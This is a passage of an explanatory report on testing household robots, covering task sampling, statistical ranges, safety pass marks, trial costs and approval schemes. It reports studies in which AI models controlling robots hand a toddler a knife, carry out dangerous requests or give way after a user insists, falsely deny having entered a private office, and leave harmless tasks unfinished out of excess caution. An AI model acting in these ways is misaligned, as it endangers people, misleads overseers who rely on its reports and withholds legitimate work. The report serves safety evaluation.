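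The secret tasks are a weak check for the same reason. The robot's score on the 15 secret tasks would have to be more than about 18 points below its score on the 45 public ones before the tester could rule out an unlucky draw. The check would catch a developer who had trained the robot only for the public tasks, but would probably miss milder cases.

Comparing two robots is easier, because both can attempt the same tasks and a hard task then counts equally against each. *ChunkTrust* (2026) tested a change in how long a robot follows each planned run of movements. Over 50 simulated tasks and 2,000 attempts per method, success rose from 56.7% to 63.5%. The researchers recalculated the gain 10,000 times with random redraws of the 50 tasks, which gave a range of 3.8 to 10 percentage points. A tester can also assign starting conditions so that every robot meets each type equally often, as *Beyond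 Binary Success* (2026) describes. Small comparisons are much less reliable. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, notes that a difference between 60% and 70% over 20 trials may be noise.

Stopping a comparison as soon as the evidence is clear saves money, and so does scoring how far a robot gets through a task instead of only whether it succeeds. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites work in which a graded score took 18 trials to establish a difference that took 80 pass-or-fail trials. But graded scores, such as the BEHAVIOR challenge's Q-score, are better suited to rankings than to claims about how much of a task list a robot can do.

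### A separate sample for safety

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 kinds of task are highly hazardous, such as lifting someone out of the bath, and together make up 2% of what the household does. A robot that hurt somebody every time it tried one would lose only two percentage points of coverage. The draw of 60 tasks would include only one or two of the 40, so they would have little effect on the average.

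Averages can hide differences between models and tasks in safety tests as well. RoboHarm, which the group Robocurve published in September 2026, gave three AI models control of real two-armed robots and asked for five deliberately dangerous acts. There were 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials (7%), according to Popular AI's *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (2026), and 20 of them came from one model refusing one task. If Robocurve split the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and the other 14 combinations of model and task produced two refusals in 280 trials.

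Testers should therefore ignore how often a task comes up when choosing safety tests, and use frequency only afterwards to estimate expected harm. They could take 30 of the most hazardous situations, including everyday tasks with something dangerous nearby, and run 50 trials of each. Another 1,500 trials would cover a harmless version of each situation, with the same room and request but no danger, bringing this second budget to 3,000 trials.

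The twins catch robots that achieve safety by refusing to work. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, paired harmless-sounding requests with dangers in the scene, such as clearing a knife off a chopping board when the only free space is a child's toy box. Each of the eleven tasks had a control version, in which, for example, the knife was a wooden spoon. When controlling a simulated robot arm, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra carried out the dangerous action in at most 10% of attempts. They also left 20% and 28% of the harmless versions unfinished, often because they stopped to ask where to pour a harmless liquid. The other four models left 9% to 12% unfinished. (Some of these failures came from the simulator, not from caution.)

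Alt also added versions with a safe way to do the job, such as a clear strip of worktop for the knife. Across the six models, 55% of attempts completed the job safely when the models described what they would do, and 29% did when they worked step by step through a control loop. The two GPT models mostly declined even when a safe way was available.

A tester also needs a script for a user who insists. When a model declined, Alt's simulated operator replied up to three times without adding any information about the danger. Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original dangerous request in 2 of 220 attempts in the control loop, but gave way in another 54 after the operator pushed back. A test that stopped at the first refusal would have missed those 54. Across all the models, three-quarters of these reversals came after the first reply, a simple reassurance.

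### Six everyday scenarios

A December 2026 study by Bhamidipaty and colleagues shows why the trials have to involve a robot, or at least a simulated one. The researchers, two of whom did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote six everyday scenarios and gave them to the five latest Claude models on general release. Each model faced each scenario both as a written hypothetical and as the controller of a simulated robot. The researchers judged the models by Anthropic's standard for its chatbots, that they should be helpful, honest and harmless.

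The models nearly always met that standard in writing, but in the simulator they often misread their surroundings and fell far short. Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. Claude Fable 5.1 entered a private office and afterwards denied it in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected it had gone in.

The two failures call for different checks. A camera or simulator log shows where the knife went, but a tester can detect a false denial only by comparing the robot's account with such a record. A trial that scores only the finished errand would count a run with a false denial as a success. Misreading the room cannot fully explain the denials, since the model at least suspected the truth. Any measure that relies on a robot's own reports, such as how often it needed help, is vulnerable to the same false reporting.

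Bhamidipaty and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures, and they warn that the results don't reflect real-world rates. Based on a hundred runs of one scene, the knife figure is between about 22% and 40%. That range doesn't show what Haiku would do in other kitchens, or how often families would ask for something in such a situation.

An inventory can supply part of the missing frequency. American adults who live with a child under 13 spend 1.2 hours a day on household activities with the child in their care. Suppose a robot fetches ten things in that time, and one fetch in 1,000 resembles the scene in the study. The expected number of knives is 10 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.003 a day, or about one a year in each home. If only one fetch in 100,000 resembles it, a family would see a case about every 90 years, but 10,000 families would see about 110 a year. The estimate depends almost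 entirely on the share of risky fetches, which the diary doesn't record and which has to come from request logs or observation in real kitchens.

Alt's results appear to conflict with this study's. Pooled over six models, dangerous actions rose from 14% of attempts in a chat to 47% in the simulator. The rise came entirely from three open-weight models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and the two GPT models showed no measurable rise. A likely reason the studies differ is that Alt included the information that revealed the danger in the model's input in every setting, whereas the models in the Anthropic study often had trouble working out their surroundings. If so, a model can handle a danger well when given the facts and still fail in a room where it has to find them. Noticing the danger is not enough either, since the models in Alt's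 study pointed it out before acting in 73% of the dangerous attempts.

Alt treats the task as the unit of evidence. Because there were only eleven tasks, the range for the rise is wide, from 22 to 43 points, even with 11,480 attempts. Alt also warns that a good score does not certify that a model is safe to put on a robot.

### Pass marks

A safety test needs a pass mark for each hazard class. *What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time, which leaves 100 mistakes a day. Those mistakes could be expensive in a factory and could kill someone in a hospital.

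One way to set a pass mark is to decide how often people could tolerate a harmful failure and divide that by how often the task comes up. The tolerances in this table are invented.

| Hazard class | Example | Tolerable harm | Pass mark | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Washing-up, twice a day | One breakage a month | 1 in 60 | 180 |
| Medium | Cooking, twice a day | One minor burn in five years | 1 in 3,650 | About 11,000 |
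| High | Lifting a person, three times a day | One fall in ten years | 1 in 11,000 | About 33,000 |

For the low class, testers could reasonably pool trials of many chores, because a chore the robot does badly would cause little damage even if pooling hid it. For the medium and high classes, the robot should have to pass each task separately.

Nothing in those classes can pass under the second budget. A robot that completes 50 trials of one situation without failing could still have a failure rate as high as 6%. Pooling all 30 situations would lower that bound to one in 500, which is still well above the limit for cooking and applies only to that mix of situations.

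The same budget is usually enough to catch a robot with a common fault. A fault as common as Haiku's with the knife would show up within ten trials 97% of the time, and one that occurs once in 20 attempts would show up within 50 trials 92% of the time. It therefore makes sense to run the small safety test first and spend money on thousands of trials only for robots that pass it.

### A claim somebody could check

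With both tests done, the maker of the invented robot could publish something like this:

> One robot, running one frozen version of its software, attempted 60 tasks from a public list of 1,000 household tasks, weighted by how often they come up. An outside tester chose the tasks and 50 occupied homes in five states at random. The maker had no data from any of the homes, and no one operated the robot remotely. The robot finished 65% of the weighted tasks (range 59% to 71%) within three times a competent person's time. In 20% it stopped and asked for help, and in 15% it failed without detecting the failure. It met the safety mark for low-hazard tasks but has not met it for any medium-hazard or high-hazard task, so it declines to cook or to lift people.

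Someone else who drew another 60 tasks from the same list should get a figure within about eight points. The claim also separates failures where the robot asks for help from those it doesn't report, because the two matter differently to a family. At 20 tasks a day, this robot would ask for help four times and leave three jobs undone or done wrong without saying so. Few buyers would call it general, though a 65% success rate alone might sound close.

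Figure's claim for Helix 2.5 needs more rewriting. Adcock wrote that the company had built the model to test whether a humanoid can "enter a home it has never seen and immediately get to work". The published results support this version:

| Part of the claim | Figure's trial, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| List | Three chores that Figure chose |
| Weights | None; by the American diary, perhaps 8 of the 119 minutes a day that people spend on household activities |
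| Places | 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, absent from the training data |
| Ability criterion | The whole chore, with no partial credit, within a time limit |
| Reliability | Towels 62% (range 54–70%), toys 40% (32–48%), beds 67% (59–74%) |
| Help | Any safety intervention by a person counted as a failure, so at most 183 of 420 attempts had one |
| Learning | Separate training for each chore, with data from other places |
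| Hazard classes | Low only |

A Figure 03 robot, using a separately trained model for each chore, completed 56% of its attempts to fold towels, tidy toys and make beds in 30 unfamiliar Bay Area rentals. Under the invented split of cleaning and laundry time from earlier, that amounts to about 4% of the time Americans spend on household activities. The ranges are calculated as if every attempt were independent. If the robot always did the same thing in the same home, they would be about twice as wide.

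The plan could use parts of Figure's method unchanged. According to 腾讯科技, each trial had its own starting layout, and Figure reset the scene the same way for every policy it compared. Adcock said Figure also released four hours of video. At five minutes each, 420 attempts would last about 35 hours, so the video presumably shows a small part of them. Recordings of every attempt, or of a random sample that an outsider picks, would let others check the scoring.

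### Who would use it, and what it would cost

Developers could use the frequency groups to decide what to work on. Raising the invented robot's success on the 600 rarest chores from 20% to 60% would add about five points of coverage. Raising its success on the 90 chores that follow the ten most common from 70% to 86% would add about as much and probably cost much less.

Insurers would care more about the safety tests, because they need the expected number of injuries per robot per year. Calculating it requires the harm rate for each task and the task's frequency, and the inventory provides the frequency. The total number of injuries also depends on fleet size. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000 humanoid shipments this year. If that many robots worked ten hours a day, an accident that happens once in a million hours of work would occur somewhere on most days.

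A standards body would be the natural choice to control the list, the weights and the pass marks, since a maker who controls any of them can raise its own score. Regulators could require the full profile whenever a company advertises a robot as general-purpose. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford have called for more thorough frameworks to make AI-enabled robots "do no harm", according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). Hazard classes with pass marks would be one part of such a framework.

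The capability test is fairly cheap. If each trial takes ten minutes and resetting the scene takes another ten, 3,000 trials would take 1,000 hours, or two and a half working days per home. Two staff at $40 an hour would cost $80,000, and paying each household $300 a day for three days would add $45,000. The total would be about $125,000 before travel, props and the robot. These prices are guesses, but a company that has committed $3.5 billion of computing to training could afford to run the test many times a year.

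Passing a dangerous task costs far more. By the same arithmetic, 33,000 lifts with dummies in place of people would cost about $900,000, and a major software update might mean starting again. Thirty such tasks would cost about $26 million. Simulation could replace some of the trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* combines many simulated attempts with a smaller number of real ones. The savings depend on how well the simulator predicts real failures. Trials with dummies are also a kind of simulation if the dummies don't struggle or slip as people might.

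### Approving one purpose at a time

A regulator could avoid most of this by approving robots for single purposes, such as moving linen in hotels or lifting patients in hospital wards. The list would have one entry, the setting would be known, and nobody would have to argue about weights. A low-hazard task needs a few hundred trials. Even lifting needs only one large test, which the maker pays for after deciding the market is worth it. Driverless taxis have expanded in much the same way, doing one task in a few cities at a time.

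Single-purpose approval suits today's robots, most of which do one job, and it seems the better route for high-hazard tasks however general robots become. It works less well for a robot sold on the promise that its owner can ask for anything, because a thousand separate approvals would be slow and owners would still ask for things that nobody had approved. Most chores are low-hazard, and the sampled test covers these with less work. Testing 60 tasks can be enough to estimate performance on 1,000 when a wrong estimate means a badly folded towel.

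It also assumes that the danger comes from the task, but in Alt's kitchen and laboratory scenes it came from whatever was nearby. Clearing a table is usually a low-hazard chore, but it becomes more dangerous when the only free surface to put things on is a toy box. A robot approved only for clearing tables would still need testing on the safety sample, with its knives, candles and toddlers, before it worked in a family's home.
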